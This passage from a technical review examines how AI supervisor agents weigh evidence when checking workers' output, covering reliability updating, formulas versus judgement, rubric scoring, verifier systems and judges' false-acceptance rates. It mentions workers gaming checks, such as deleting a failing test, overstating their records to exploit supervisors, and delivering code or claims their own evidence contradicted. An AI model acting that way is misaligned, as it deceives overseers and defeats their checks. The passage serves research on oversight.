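These results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments give models different cues, and a model can respond strongly to one cue and ignore another. A stated accuracy is in the prompt, but the model has to learn a news site's reputation in training, where popular sites may appear more often than reliable ones. A label such as "expert" or "government agency" is easy to recognise but is weak evidence of how often the source is right.

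The way a record is presented probably also affects how much models use it. Shapira and colleagues put a percentage beside the claim, while Zhang and colleagues put counts of past successes inside a longer scenario. Restating those counts made two of the Qwen models use them more, which supports this explanation.

But models also differ, and some differences recur across experiments. GPT-5.4 and several Qwen models gave little weight to stated records in both Zhang and colleagues' scenarios and Ravikiran and Vohra's questions, while Claude models gave them intermediate weight. Newer models aren't always better at this. GPT-6 Sol followed the records completely where GPT-5.4 had almost ignored them, but Qwen3.8-27B, the newest Qwen model, ignored them entirely. An engineer therefore can't use a model's age, or its ability to describe a source's record, to predict how it will treat reliability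 as a supervisor.

### Is the update the right size?

A model that responds to reliability may still respond too much or too little. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models' updates correlated more strongly with the updates the theorem requires. However, a model that always moved half as far as it should would have a perfect correlation, so this measure can't show whether updates are the right size.

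Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured the size directly. They told two small models that a predictor was right with probability r on four-option questions and otherwise chose one of the three wrong answers at random. If the model accepts this description, the predictor's choice should raise the log-odds of that answer by

log(3r / (1 − r))

This is the voting weight for four options given earlier. It is zero for a predictor that guesses at random (25%) and negative for one that does worse. The models' average shifts were very different:

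| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Qwen 3.5-2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |
| 99% | 5.69 | 4.31 | 1.95 |

Raising the predictor's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 to the log-odds, but it added only 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma. A predictor that was just guessing should have had no influence, but it multiplied the odds by about 15 for Qwen and 5 for Gemma. Qwen was almost exactly right at 95%, so testing only that level would have made it look well calibrated. Both models reacted too strongly to weak evidence and too weakly to the strongest evidence, as people did in the experiments on weak and strong signals. Both models could move away from an answer when a professor said it was wrong, but not when a predictor's poor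 record implied it was wrong.

These models have only about 2 billion parameters. In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) tested whether a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its answer when it should. Suppose a model is 80% sure of one of two answers (odds of 4 to 1), and a source that is right 75% of the time supports the other. The source's report divides the odds by 3, leaving 4 to 3, so the model should keep its answer. If the source were right 90% of the time, the report would divide the odds by 9 and the model should switch. In general, the model should switch only if the source's reliability is higher than its own confidence.

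Qwen made the right decision 64% of the time, or 72% when the prompt explained how to treat sources. Training on pairs of better and worse responses raised this to 84%, but the examples had to cover different levels of reliability. When training rewarded the model only for resisting pressure and accepting testimony, it learned to follow both reliable sources and sources no better than a coin toss. The successful version still relied on the accuracy that a source claimed for itself, even when a separate audit gave another figure. This is a serious weakness because a worker could exploit it by overstating its own record.

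The weight a track record deserves also depends on its length. A source that was right in 48 of 64 cases has the same success rate as one that was right in 3 of 4, but new results should change the estimate of its reliability less. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of updating with coin tosses in nine open models in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They gave each model earlier tosses, then 16 new ones, and calculated how many new tosses the earlier evidence was worth. For an ideal observer, 64 earlier tosses are worth 64 new ones. The models treated them as worth between 20 and 53 when they read the full sequence, and between 9 and 151 when they read a summary of the same counts. Models with up to 397 billion parameters came no closer to 64 than ones with 8 billion. When the counts were first written down in a reasoning step, the figure was between 58 and 67 for both the full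 sequence and the summary.

The strongest models can get very close to the exact answer when the prompt supplies every number they need. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave four models six reports, three from each of two sources, about a question with two possible answers. Each report was right with probability 0.65, and the prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. If all six reports are independent and agree, even odds become 41 to 1, a probability of 0.98. Counting only one report from each source gives a probability of 0.78.

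When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol almost perfectly followed an instruction to count each source once, and their average squared error rose by 0.0440 and 0.0441. Following the rule exactly gives an error of 0.0441, so their answers without the instruction must have been almost exactly right. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction much less closely but became more accurate, because its answers without the instruction had been further from the correct ones.

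Every report in this experiment had the same reliability, so the results don't show whether Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol would correctly weight a source that is right 90% of the time against one that is right 60% of the time. Guo and colleagues varied reliability and calculated the correct update, but they tested only very small models. A supervisor needs to account for differences in reliability and work out the correct update, usually with error rates that differ between sound and faulty work. None of these experiments tests a frontier model on that task.

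## Should a fixed rule or the checker's own judgement combine the evidence?

If a language model weighs its sources unreliably, a formula can do the weighing instead. The supervisor in the running example could read all three items about the patch and reach its own verdict, or it could report what each item shows and let a formula turn the reports into a verdict. A formula treats identical reports the same way, and anyone can check its arithmetic, but it can use only the kinds of evidence its designer thought of.

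Researchers have compared human judgement with fixed rules since the 1920s. In clinical prediction, a person considers the facts informally and reaches a conclusion. In mechanical prediction, a formula, table or program combines the facts, some of which may be human impressions.

### Clinicians against formulas

In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people on parole from Illinois prisons. He listed 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable in each case. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

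In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the roughly 20 such comparisons that existed in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formulas did at least as well as the clinicians in all but one, and a later correction turned that one into a tie.

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) summarises an analysis of 136 studies on predicting medical diagnoses, success in training, violence, bankruptcy and many other outcomes. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 64 studies, clinicians in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A difference counted as clear if it was at least as large as that between 60% and 50% correct predictions. The full analysis, which Grove and four colleagues published in 2000, gives almost the same tally (63, 8 and 65) and found that formulas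 were about 10% more accurate on average.

The clinicians always had at least as much information as the formula, and in most of the studies they had everything the formula used and more. This makes the formulas' record more impressive, and it may explain some of the ties. The eight studies that favoured clinicians had no obvious feature in common, so we can't use them to identify a type of case that people should decide for themselves. The clinicians' experience and training made little difference.

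Formulas can also work well with subjective inputs. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for 343 people with schizophrenia, the psychologist Wittman used a scale of 30 ratings from patients' histories and psychiatric examinations. Some of the ratings were highly interpretive, and Wittman set their weights by judgement. The scale predicted the outcome correctly for about 81% of patients, compared with 45% for the psychiatric staff. A supervisor could work the same way, with a language model judging each item and a rule combining the judgements.

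Clinicians did as well as the formulas in nearly half of the studies, so the case for formulas is mainly that they rarely do worse and usually take less work. The analysis also can't show whether people are good at knowing when to abstain, because Grove and Meehl excluded comparisons in which clinicians could decline the hard cases but the formula could not.

### Why consistency helps

A formula gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, but a person may not. Suppose that a formula's predictions have a correlation of 0.57 with the outcome. A clinician uses exactly the same weights but applies them unevenly, so the clinician's predictions have a correlation of 0.88 with the formula's. If the deviations are random, the clinician's correlation with the outcome is the product of the two:

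0.57 × 0.88 = 0.50

Grove and Meehl give 0.57 against 0.50 as an example of a gap just large enough to count as a clear win. Here, the clinician loses by that much despite having all the information the formula uses.

A formula can be more accurate than the person it imitates. In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to clinicians' diagnoses from a personality test. The formulas usually identified the true diagnosis slightly better than the clinicians had, because they kept each clinician's general approach and removed the random variation.

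Language models can be inconsistent too, even if they always give the same answer to the same prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, some models' choices depended heavily on the order of the reports. A formula that adds up log likelihood ratios gives the same result in any order, although the model may still misread individual reports. In HALLMARK, a fixed cascade wrongly flagged far fewer valid citations than GPT-5.1 did when the model read the same tool's output and made its own decision.

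A fixed rule's consistency helps only if the rule is at least roughly right, because a bad rule repeats its mistakes. In Pavlíček and colleagues' system, for example, validation rules overturned correct verdicts.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known objection to formulas. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and an observer then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula takes no account of broken legs, because they are so rare that none appeared in the data behind it. Any sensible person would ignore the formula, even without having seen such a case before, because they know that serious injuries keep people at home.

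A supervisor can face the same situation. Suppose the tests pass, the reviewer has no objection and the worker reports success, so the formula gives a probability of 0.87 that the bug is fixed. Then the supervisor notices that the worker deleted the test that used to fail. The formula has no term for deleted tests, but the supervisor should reject the patch or at least look further.

It is hard to decide what counts as a broken leg. A 0.87 probability that a patch is sound means odds of about 7 to 1, so if both kinds of error are equally bad, a new fact should reverse the verdict only if it is more than seven times as likely in a faulty patch as in a sound one. A deleted test probably meets this standard, while an unusual coding style doesn't.

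People tend to find too many exceptions to a rule. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported that clinicians who were free to override a formula made more wrong changes than right ones. Suppose a formula accepts 100 patches, of which 13 are faulty. If a supervisor overrules 20 of these acceptances, catching 8 of the 13 faulty patches but rejecting 12 sound ones, the number of errors rises from 13 to 17, because 5 faulty patches are still accepted and 12 sound ones are now rejected.

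Exceptions may still matter more for a supervisor than they did for these clinicians. The people on parole in Burgess's study had no chance to adapt to his list of factors. A coding agent trained against a fixed set of checks may learn ways to pass them without doing the work, and each new trick is an exception that the formula doesn't account for.

### Wu's evidence record

In *Split the Labor*, the paper that described count-scale drift, Wu proposes a way to divide the work. A model reads each source separately and returns a record with four fields, and a fixed rule combines the records. If the reviewer objects to the patch, the record might look like this:

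| Field | Example | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The bug remains | A hedged paragraph leaves it unclear which verdict the source supports |
| Reliability grade | High, because the reviewer cites a changed line | Somebody has to guess how much the source should count |
| Reason | An empty file still causes a crash | Nobody can check the reading |
| Provenance | Reviewer B, working from the original bug report | Nobody can trace the verdict to its sources or recognise copies |

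The reliability grade is a category, such as low or high, because models' stated confidence is often poorly calibrated. Wu bases the grade on things a program can observe, such as whether the source is long enough to be informative and whether the reader gave a reason grounded in the text. An engineer can then measure how often each grade was right in past cases and set the weights accordingly.

A reader is more likely to find a well-grounded reason when the hypothesis is true, so the grade is evidence about the hypothesis as well as about the reader's reliability. Wu expects a formula that ignores this to understate the support for a true hypothesis.

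Separating the reading of sources from the rule that combines the evidence lets an engineer replace the reader without changing the rule, or correct the rule without rereading any source. The rule can also return no verdict when the records fall short of its threshold, while a model required to give a conclusion will usually give one even then.

The main disadvantage of reading sources separately is that no reader considers them all together. Someone also has to estimate the error rates, and estimate them again whenever the model or its prompt changes. Wu recommends separate reading when the number of sources varies, their reliability differs enough to affect verdicts, the user needs to see the basis for a conclusion, and a wrong answer is worse than none. When there are only a few similar sources and they don't conflict, Wu prefers to give them all to one model.

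Wu's evidence for the proposal is thin. The experiment compared ways of reading the records of past cases to identify the reasons for each outcome. Only 33 cases were available for the comparison:

| How the model read the records | Share of its answers that were right | Share of the true reasons it found | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 64.5% | 60.7% | 0.614 |
| One at a time, with earlier records as context | 82.4% | 45.9% | 0.587 |
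| One at a time, with the most common reason as a fallback | 77.2% | 55.4% | 0.614 |

Wu's recommended arrangement, in the last row, had the same F1 score as reading everything together. Separate reading gave fewer wrong answers but missed more reasons. The hand-set threshold could explain this, since a stricter threshold would have the same effect. With 33 cases, none of the differences is statistically reliable.

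The experiment also used only one combination rule, so it can't show whether a better one would have helped. Wu had removed all the cases in which the reason was not clear from the records, and those are where a system that can abstain should have the greatest advantage.

### Adding up a rubric or giving one score

Rubric grading offers a more direct comparison. A judge can assess each criterion separately while a formula adds up the results, or it can read the whole rubric and give one overall score. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried both methods to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and its scores served as the reward.

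In the explicit method, the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is

sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a known pitfall has a weight of 0.9. In the implicit method, the judge reads the same criteria and importance labels but gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

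The overall rating produced the best trained model. Gunjal and colleagues concluded that fixed sums are easier to interpret and control but can be brittle. One of their rubrics, on how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood, shows how this could happen. It has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. An answer that recommends the wrong dose but meets the other six criteria scores 4.3 / 5.3, or 0.81. An answer that gives the right dose but omits two important details and the optional one scores 3.6 / 5.3, or 0.68. A judge giving an overall rating could recognise that the wrong dose matters more than everything else. A different fixed rule, one that fails any answer missing an essential criterion, would also reject the wrong dose.

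This result doesn't isolate the effect of how the evidence is combined. Under the explicit method, the judge also assesses each criterion separately, so the individual judgements may have changed along with the rule. In addition, the reward that works best for training a model is not necessarily the most accurate verdict on a finished piece of work.

The importance labels contributed little in a further test. On 1,000 medical prompts, the trained model scored 37.2% with the full rubrics and 38.8% when Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so having enough criteria apparently mattered more than labelling their importance.

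### What reweighting can and can't fix

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, isolated the effect of the formula. They kept the criteria and the judge's decisions fixed, changed only how the scores were combined, and measured how often the total favoured the better of two answers:

| Way of combining the same judgements | DeepSeek V4 Flash as judge | Llama 3.1 405B as judge |
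|---|---|---|
| One list, weighted by importance | 73.20% | 73.00% |
| Grouped into a hierarchy | 72.60% | 71.33% |
| One list, with an alternative weighting scheme | 72.20% | 73.27% |
| A hierarchy with the alternative weighting | 72.53% | 71.33% |

The largest improvement over the simple list was 0.27 percentage points, and most changes made the results worse. However, the simple list already used importance weights, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen without them.

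The context in which the judge read each criterion mattered more. Qian and colleagues edited good answers to violate known criteria, then tested whether a judge could identify exactly which ones. When the violations were in different parts of the rubric, DeepSeek did this for 23.9% of answers if it read each criterion alone, and for 28.2% if it also saw the broader headings above the criterion. The figure fell to 16.4% when the judge first chose which headings might contain a problem and checked only those, because wrongly skipping a heading meant missing every violation under it. Judging criteria separately therefore works better when the judge also sees where each one fits in the rubric.

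Giving criteria equal weights doesn't guarantee them equal influence, as Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. Their judge scores an answer on each criterion by how much more probability it assigns to "yes" than to "no". The gap between the average score of answers that meet a criterion and that of answers that don't is wider for some criteria than for others. When a formula averages the scores, a criterion's influence is proportional to this gap, which Fan and colleagues call its gain.

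With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.3. A criterion one standard deviation above the mean therefore had about 2.5 times as much influence as a criterion one standard deviation below it, although both had the same official weight.

When Fan and colleagues rescaled the scores to give every criterion the same gain, the results got worse, even though the rescaling used the true labels, which a real system wouldn't have. The share of groups of answers that the formula ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another.

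Rescaling can do harm because it divides each score by the gain. If the gain is small, this greatly magnifies the random error in the score. The theory of likelihood ratios points in the opposite direction. If the errors are normally distributed with variance σ², then

log likelihood ratio = (gain / σ²) × (score − midpoint)

where the midpoint lies halfway between the average scores for "met" and "not met". For a given amount of error, a criterion with a larger gain should have a larger multiplier, because the judge can distinguish the two cases more clearly.

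Unequal gains can still cause mistakes. Fan and colleagues' formula ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better answer, but only 86.4% when it favoured the worse one. They therefore limit how far any single criterion can move the total, and report that this gave more accurate rankings than the other methods they tested.

Reweighting can also help if the system first gathers new information about its own judgements. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask the judge about each criterion in six wordings and give the criterion less weight if the answers disagree. They set the scale by comparing this disagreement with about 2,000 judgements that already have correct labels. They report that this method agreed with human preferences better than equal weighting did on five benchmarks.

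In one of their examples, an anxious user asks for advice about an interview, and the judge wrongly marks a curt reply as empathetic in tone. The curt reply then meets four of the five criteria and the kinder one meets three, so a single doubtful judgement reverses the result.

This result is compatible with Qian and colleagues' finding. They reweighted fixed judgements, and a formula can't recover information about reliability that nobody collected. Pan and colleagues collected that information by asking more questions to learn which judgements were unreliable.

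### When to use a fixed rule

The case for a fixed rule gets stronger as the number of items grows. A person can fairly easily check a verdict based on three items, but not one based on fifty. Peng and colleagues found that judges become less accurate when they have to assess several things at once. A formula can apply the same standard to cases with different numbers of items, provided it uses likelihood ratios instead of points.

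A rule is also a better choice when the evidence varies widely in quality, because ignoring the differences then does more harm and language models often fail to allow for them. If the items are about equally good, or labelled cases are scarce, a simple count may be enough. Burgess's list needed no fitted weights, although Grove and Meehl found that weighted formulas generally did better than unweighted sums.

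A checker that reads everything together has an advantage when one item changes what another item shows. Suppose the test log shows that the tests passed at 10:00, and the file history shows that the worker last changed the code at 10:05. Neither item is suspicious on its own, but together they show that the tests ran on an older version. If the pass therefore carries no information about the current patch, the probability that the bug is fixed falls from 0.54 to 0.27. Separate readers would miss this unless one of them had both items or the rule compared the times.

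Such interactions are more common in some tasks than in others. In the studies of human prediction, formulas that allowed for interactions were only about two percentage points more accurate than simpler ones, after Grove and Meehl set aside one unusually large study. But researchers had chosen the inputs to those formulas in advance. A supervisor examining unfamiliar work may not know which items to compare until it has read them.

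A fixed rule also helps if somebody later challenges the verdict, because the stored records and the arithmetic show exactly how each item affected the result. A model can explain its overall judgement, but the explanation may not match the verdict, as in the replies where a judge marked every relevant passage as refuting a claim and then answered "supported".

For repeated decisions, a reasonable default is to have a model read and grade the items, use a fixed rule to combine its findings, and let the model report any decisive fact the rule doesn't cover. The supervisor should then state that fact and escalate the case instead of quietly changing the weights. For a one-off case with a few closely connected items, reading them all together is probably better.

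The evidence for this default comes mostly from human clinicians. None of the rubric studies compares a frontier model's overall verdict on finished work with a fitted formula that combines the same model's findings. An engineer could still use Wu's records to compare formulas, by applying each one to the stored findings without calling the model again. Wu acknowledges that if likelihood ratios did no better than counting votes, the practical recommendation would fail even though the mathematical argument would still hold.

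## How should a supervisor agent be built and tested?

The running example has so far taken the evidence as given. A real supervisor has to decide what to check and gather some of the evidence itself before applying any rule to combine it. Its builder also has to find out how often the supervisor lets faulty work through.

### One review, from request to verdict

Suppose the user asked for a fix to a program that crashes when it opens an empty file. A review of the patch could go as follows:

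1. The supervisor lists the requirements from the user's request before it reads the worker's account. The program must open an empty file without crashing, it must treat other files as before, and the delivered version must contain the change.
2. It gathers evidence that the worker did not supply. It runs the tests on the delivered files instead of relying on the worker's log, and it runs the program on the user's own empty file.
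3. It records the provenance of each item, as in Wu's evidence record, including which version of the code the item concerns.
4. It grades each item by how often items of that kind appeared with sound and with faulty patches in the past.
5. A fixed rule adds up the log likelihood ratios, counting items that report the same fact only once.
6. The supervisor compares the result with its limits and accepts or rejects the patch. If the result falls between the limits, it abstains, and then either runs another check or escalates the case to a person.

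The reviewer's objection in this case was that an empty file still causes a crash. The supervisor can now see for itself whether that is true, so once it has run the program, the objection adds nothing. Suppose that 98% of sound patches and 15% of faulty ones pass this check, and that this one passes:

| Evidence item | Provenance | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The tests pass | The supervisor ran them on the delivered files | 3.17 |
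| The program opens the empty file | The supervisor ran it on the user's file | 6.53 |
| A reviewer says that an empty file still causes a crash | Reviewer B, working from the bug report | 1 (the run replaces it) |
| The worker reports success | The worker's final message | 1.10 |

From even odds, the probability that the patch is sound rises to 0.96. By the limits calculated earlier for a supervisor that can escalate, this is high enough to accept the patch under equal costs (0.80) or for the prototype (0.91), but not for the payment system (0.99). If the program had crashed, the probability would have fallen to 0.08, and the supervisor should have rejected the patch in all three cases.

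Before the run, the supervisor's best option was to escalate, with a loss of 0.20. If all errors carry equal loss, the run lowers the expected loss to about 0.06, so it is worth doing if the run itself adds a loss of less than 0.14.

### Evidence outside the submitted text

A judge that reads only what the worker submitted may not have the deciding evidence. This can happen in two ways (You et al.). Some evidence is in the state of the outside world, such as files, database records or the result of running a program. Other evidence is facts the judge doesn't know, such as the current recommended dose of a drug. A judge that can't look up such facts has to rely on its training, and it may reject a valid approach because it has never seen it.

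The ability to gather evidence doesn't guarantee better verdicts. You et al. compared five judges that use tools or run several checks with three that only reason about the text. On JudgeBench, the best of the five scored 66.7% and the best of the three scored 67.7%. The other four evidence-gathering judges scored between 44.8% and 51.9%, about what guessing would give. However, the judges ran on different models, and this kind of test supplies both answers in full, which leaves little evidence to gather. The results are more relevant to choosing between two texts than to checking whether a file has changed.

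Gathering evidence can also introduce errors. A judge can check the wrong claim or misread a tool's output, and the trail of evidence will still make its verdict look well supported.

The worker's record is also worth reading, because it may contain evidence that the worker ignored. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. In one run, an agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

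Wang and colleagues estimated that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught the mistake in 74% of the runs. They did not add such a judge to test this, and a language model did the annotation without a human check of its consistency. In 29 runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but the agents never fully corrected it. They typically changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it. A supervisor that rejects work should therefore say which belief is false and what evidence shows this.

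### How Agent-as-a-Verifier reaches a verdict

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built a system that follows much of the procedure above. Language models fill six roles, from listing claims to reviewing evidence, but none of them can approve the work. An ordinary program calculates every verdict from their findings.

The first role turns the worker's record into a graph of which claims rest on which others. The second turns each claim into a set of checks that should together establish it. For the final claim, that the task is done, the second role sees only the task and some information about the starting state. Withholding the worker's account and the delivered files keeps the worker from narrowing the task to something easier, such as "the provided tests pass".

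Each check specifies the kind of evidence that can settle it. The record of the worker's actions is enough for some checks, while others require inspecting the delivered files or running the program. A check can be mandatory or advisory.

A third role, the critic, looks for mistakes in the list of checks. It tries to describe a case where every check passes but the claim is false, which would mean a check is missing. It also tries to describe a case where the claim is true but a check fails, which would mean the check is too strict. These are the two main errors, partial satisfaction and requirement expansion, that Peng and colleagues found in judges. If the critic's objection still stands after four rounds, the claim stays unverified.

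The other three roles choose a method for each check, carry it out and review the result. The result can be that the condition holds, the evidence refutes it, the check cannot be run in the available environment, or the check failed to complete. A crashed check therefore never counts as evidence for or against the work, unlike the failed lookups in the citation checkers.

The program then gives the final claim one of five verdicts, listed here from best to worst:

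| Verdict | When the program gives it |
|---|---|
| Verified | All checks hold on conclusive evidence, including some from the delivered work itself |
| Supported | All checks hold, but some of the evidence is limited |
| Partial | No check failed, but at least one was impossible to run or an advisory condition was not met |
| Unverified | A check did not complete, or all the evidence comes from the worker's record |
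| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that the work violates a mandatory condition |

Under a weakest-link rule, each intermediate claim gets the worst verdict among its own and those of the claims it depends on. Suppose the worker argues that the crash comes from reading the first line of the file, and that checking the file's length first will therefore prevent it. If the system can't verify the first claim, it treats the second as unverified too, even if the second passes its own checks.

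This rule doesn't apply to the final claim, because its checks come from the task and not from the worker's argument. A worker can misdiagnose a bug and still fix it. If the patched program opens the empty file and handles other files as before, the wrong diagnosis removes one argument for the patch but doesn't make the patch faulty.

### What the system got right and wrong

Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that agents carry out on the command line. For each task, the system had to choose the best of five recorded runs. The choice mattered for only 36 tasks, because in the others all the runs had passed or all had failed. The system chose a passing run on 30 of the 36. A rival method that compares the text of the runs and scores them did so on 24 with the same model, and on about 28 in its best published setup, which used a different model.

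The scoring method had trouble separating good runs from bad ones, since 77% of its scores were between 0.45 and 0.55. But the comparison favours the new system in two ways. When several runs tied for first place, the task counted as a success if any of them had passed, which helps a scale with few steps because it is more likely to produce ties than a fine-grained score. The new system also took tens of minutes per run, while each of the rival's comparisons took seconds, so some of the lead may come from the extra computing rather than the structure.

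The system can also check an agent's claims while the agent is still working. With this help, the same agent solved 11 of 12 mathematics problems instead of 8, 73 of 87 command-line tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37. Across the three sets, it solved 30 tasks only with the verifier and 9 only without it. The agent tried each task once in each condition, and the runs with the verifier took about ten times as long. Sun and colleagues did not compare these results with those of an agent given the same extra time to check its own work.

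In one case, the system found a fault that the benchmark had missed. The task was to write a fast routine that finds a matrix's largest eigenvalue and the matching eigenvector, and the results had to satisfy a stated equation. The worker's shortcut for two-by-two matrices fails when the entries differ enormously in size. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the routine's output violated the equation. The benchmark's correctness tests use only one random matrix of each size. The worker's own stress test had already shown a failure of this kind, but the worker delivered the code anyway.

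The system chose badly on six tasks, for three different reasons. In two tasks, it verified a failed run because it checked the worker's result against something the worker had produced, which made the evidence circular. In two others, it refuted the only successful run because it read one clause of the task too literally. In the last two, it could not run the checks that would have settled the verdict.

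Sun and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra in every role and judged some of the difficult cases again to learn which errors a better model would fix. In one task, the worker had to find the document that ranked fifth by similarity to a query. Luna had verified a wrong answer by checking it against the worker's faulty ranking. Terra treated that ranking only as something the worker had reported, and returned "partial". On another run of the same task, Luna had refuted a correct answer because no output displayed the version number of a required package. Terra judged that a successful run with the installed package could establish the version even if no output displayed it.

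Both models still made two errors. They verified a database recovery by checking it against the database the worker had repaired, and they refuted a successful video program because it imported "sys", a standard part of Python, when the task had named only three other libraries. These were cases in which Luna was known to have made mistakes, so they can't show how much more accurate Terra is overall. But they suggest that a supervisor needs an explicit rule about provenance, whichever model it runs on. For the patch, the supervisor should use the user's empty file, not a test file the worker made.

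### What is lost in summaries and delegation

The record of a long task may be too long for a supervisor to read in full, so the supervisor may read a shortened version or see only that another agent handled part of the work. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) measured how this affects verdicts. Seven models judged about 2,200 cases from four benchmarks, first with the full record and then with part of it hidden behind a marker. The work, the question and the correct answer stayed the same.

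They hid the evidence in three ways. Macro abstraction presents several operations as a single larger action. Delegation presents a block of work as another agent's. Compaction replaces the earlier history with a marker and leaves the most recent steps visible. Of the judges' verdicts that were correct with the full record, 31.0% were no longer correct under macro abstraction, 30.9% under delegation and 20.3% under compaction.

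A lost verdict could be wrong or missing, and the proportions depended on how the judge worked. The figures for macro abstraction were:

| Method | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The judge gives a verdict directly | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| The judge first assesses whether the evidence is sufficient | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| The judge does this and then audits its own verdict | 9.4% | 39.9% |

The direct method lost the fewest verdicts but gave the most wrong ones. If the marker hides the deciding evidence, abstaining is the right response, so the headline figure of 31.0% overstates the harm. Compared with the first method, the second avoids 5.2 wrong verdicts per hundred but produces 23.3 more abstentions, so it is better if escalating a case is less than about 22% as bad as a wrong verdict. This comparison is rough because each row covers the cases that its method judged correctly at first,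 and those cases differ between methods.

A fourth method let the judge request the hidden records, but it still lost 25.0% of correct verdicts under macro abstraction. The option helped some models greatly. On AgentDojo, which tests whether agents resist malicious instructions hidden in their tools' output, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 95.2% of its correct verdicts when it had to assess whether the evidence was sufficient, but only 3.4% when it could ask for more. GPT-OSS 120B did worse when it could ask for more, with its losses rising from 41.7% to 55.7%.

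Restoring the hidden material recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts, though some of these would have come back anyway. In a smaller test with two models, asking again with the same partial evidence recovered 23–33%. Adding the names and order of the hidden actions recovered 34–54%, and restoring everything recovered 74–83%. Part of the loss therefore came from the judges' inconsistency, but a list of actions was a poor substitute for the actual outputs.

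The percentages don't predict what a particular summary will lose, because a real summary would keep some of the information that these markers removed and might also introduce mistakes. A supervisor can still use a summary to decide where to look. It should link each line of the summary to the original record and open the original for any item that could change the verdict.

### How often does the supervisor accept faulty work?

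The most important figure for a supervisor is its false negative rate, the probability that it accepts the work given that the worker has made an error. Wang and colleagues write the overall rate of false acceptance as a product:

P(worker errs and supervisor accepts) = P(worker errs) × P(supervisor accepts | worker errs)

They recommend measuring the last term directly, because overall accuracy can hide it.

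Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured this probability for three judges on patches from 35 coding agents. The patches were for 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The judges read the issue and the patch but couldn't run anything:

| Judge | Failed patches accepted, median across agents | Range across agents | Successful patches rejected, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% |
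| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% |

At GPT-6 Sol's median rates, about a third of the patches it accepts will be faulty if half of the incoming patches are faulty. Some patches counted as failed may be sound, because the tests that define failure can require more than the issue does. A separate model disputed 23% of the sampled failures that most of the judges had accepted. Adjusting for such disputes lowered GPT-6 Sol's average rate only from 36.7% to 34.3%.

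On the same issues, the judges were 21 to 26 points more likely to accept a failed patch if it came from the more successful half of the agents. A capable agent's mistakes may look more like correct work, but Li did not establish the cause. The agent's final message doesn't seem to be responsible. When Li showed it to the judges along with the patch, their acceptance of failed patches changed by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

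### When the worker changes

Because the judges' error rates depend on the worker, an engineer can't measure them once and reuse the figures for the next version. A standard correction shows what goes wrong. It estimates how often the worker succeeds from the share of its work that the judge accepts:

success rate = (share accepted − share of failures accepted) / (share of successes accepted − share of failures accepted)

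Suppose two versions of a worker each succeed half the time. With the old version, the judge accepts 90% of successes and 60% of failures, so it accepts 75% of the work. The new version's failures are more convincing and the judge accepts 66% of them, which raises the total to 78%. The uncorrected acceptance rate rises 3 points even though the worker is no better. Correcting it with the old version's error rates makes the mistake larger, because the estimated success rate becomes (0.78 − 0.60) / 0.30, or 60%, an apparent improvement of 10 points.

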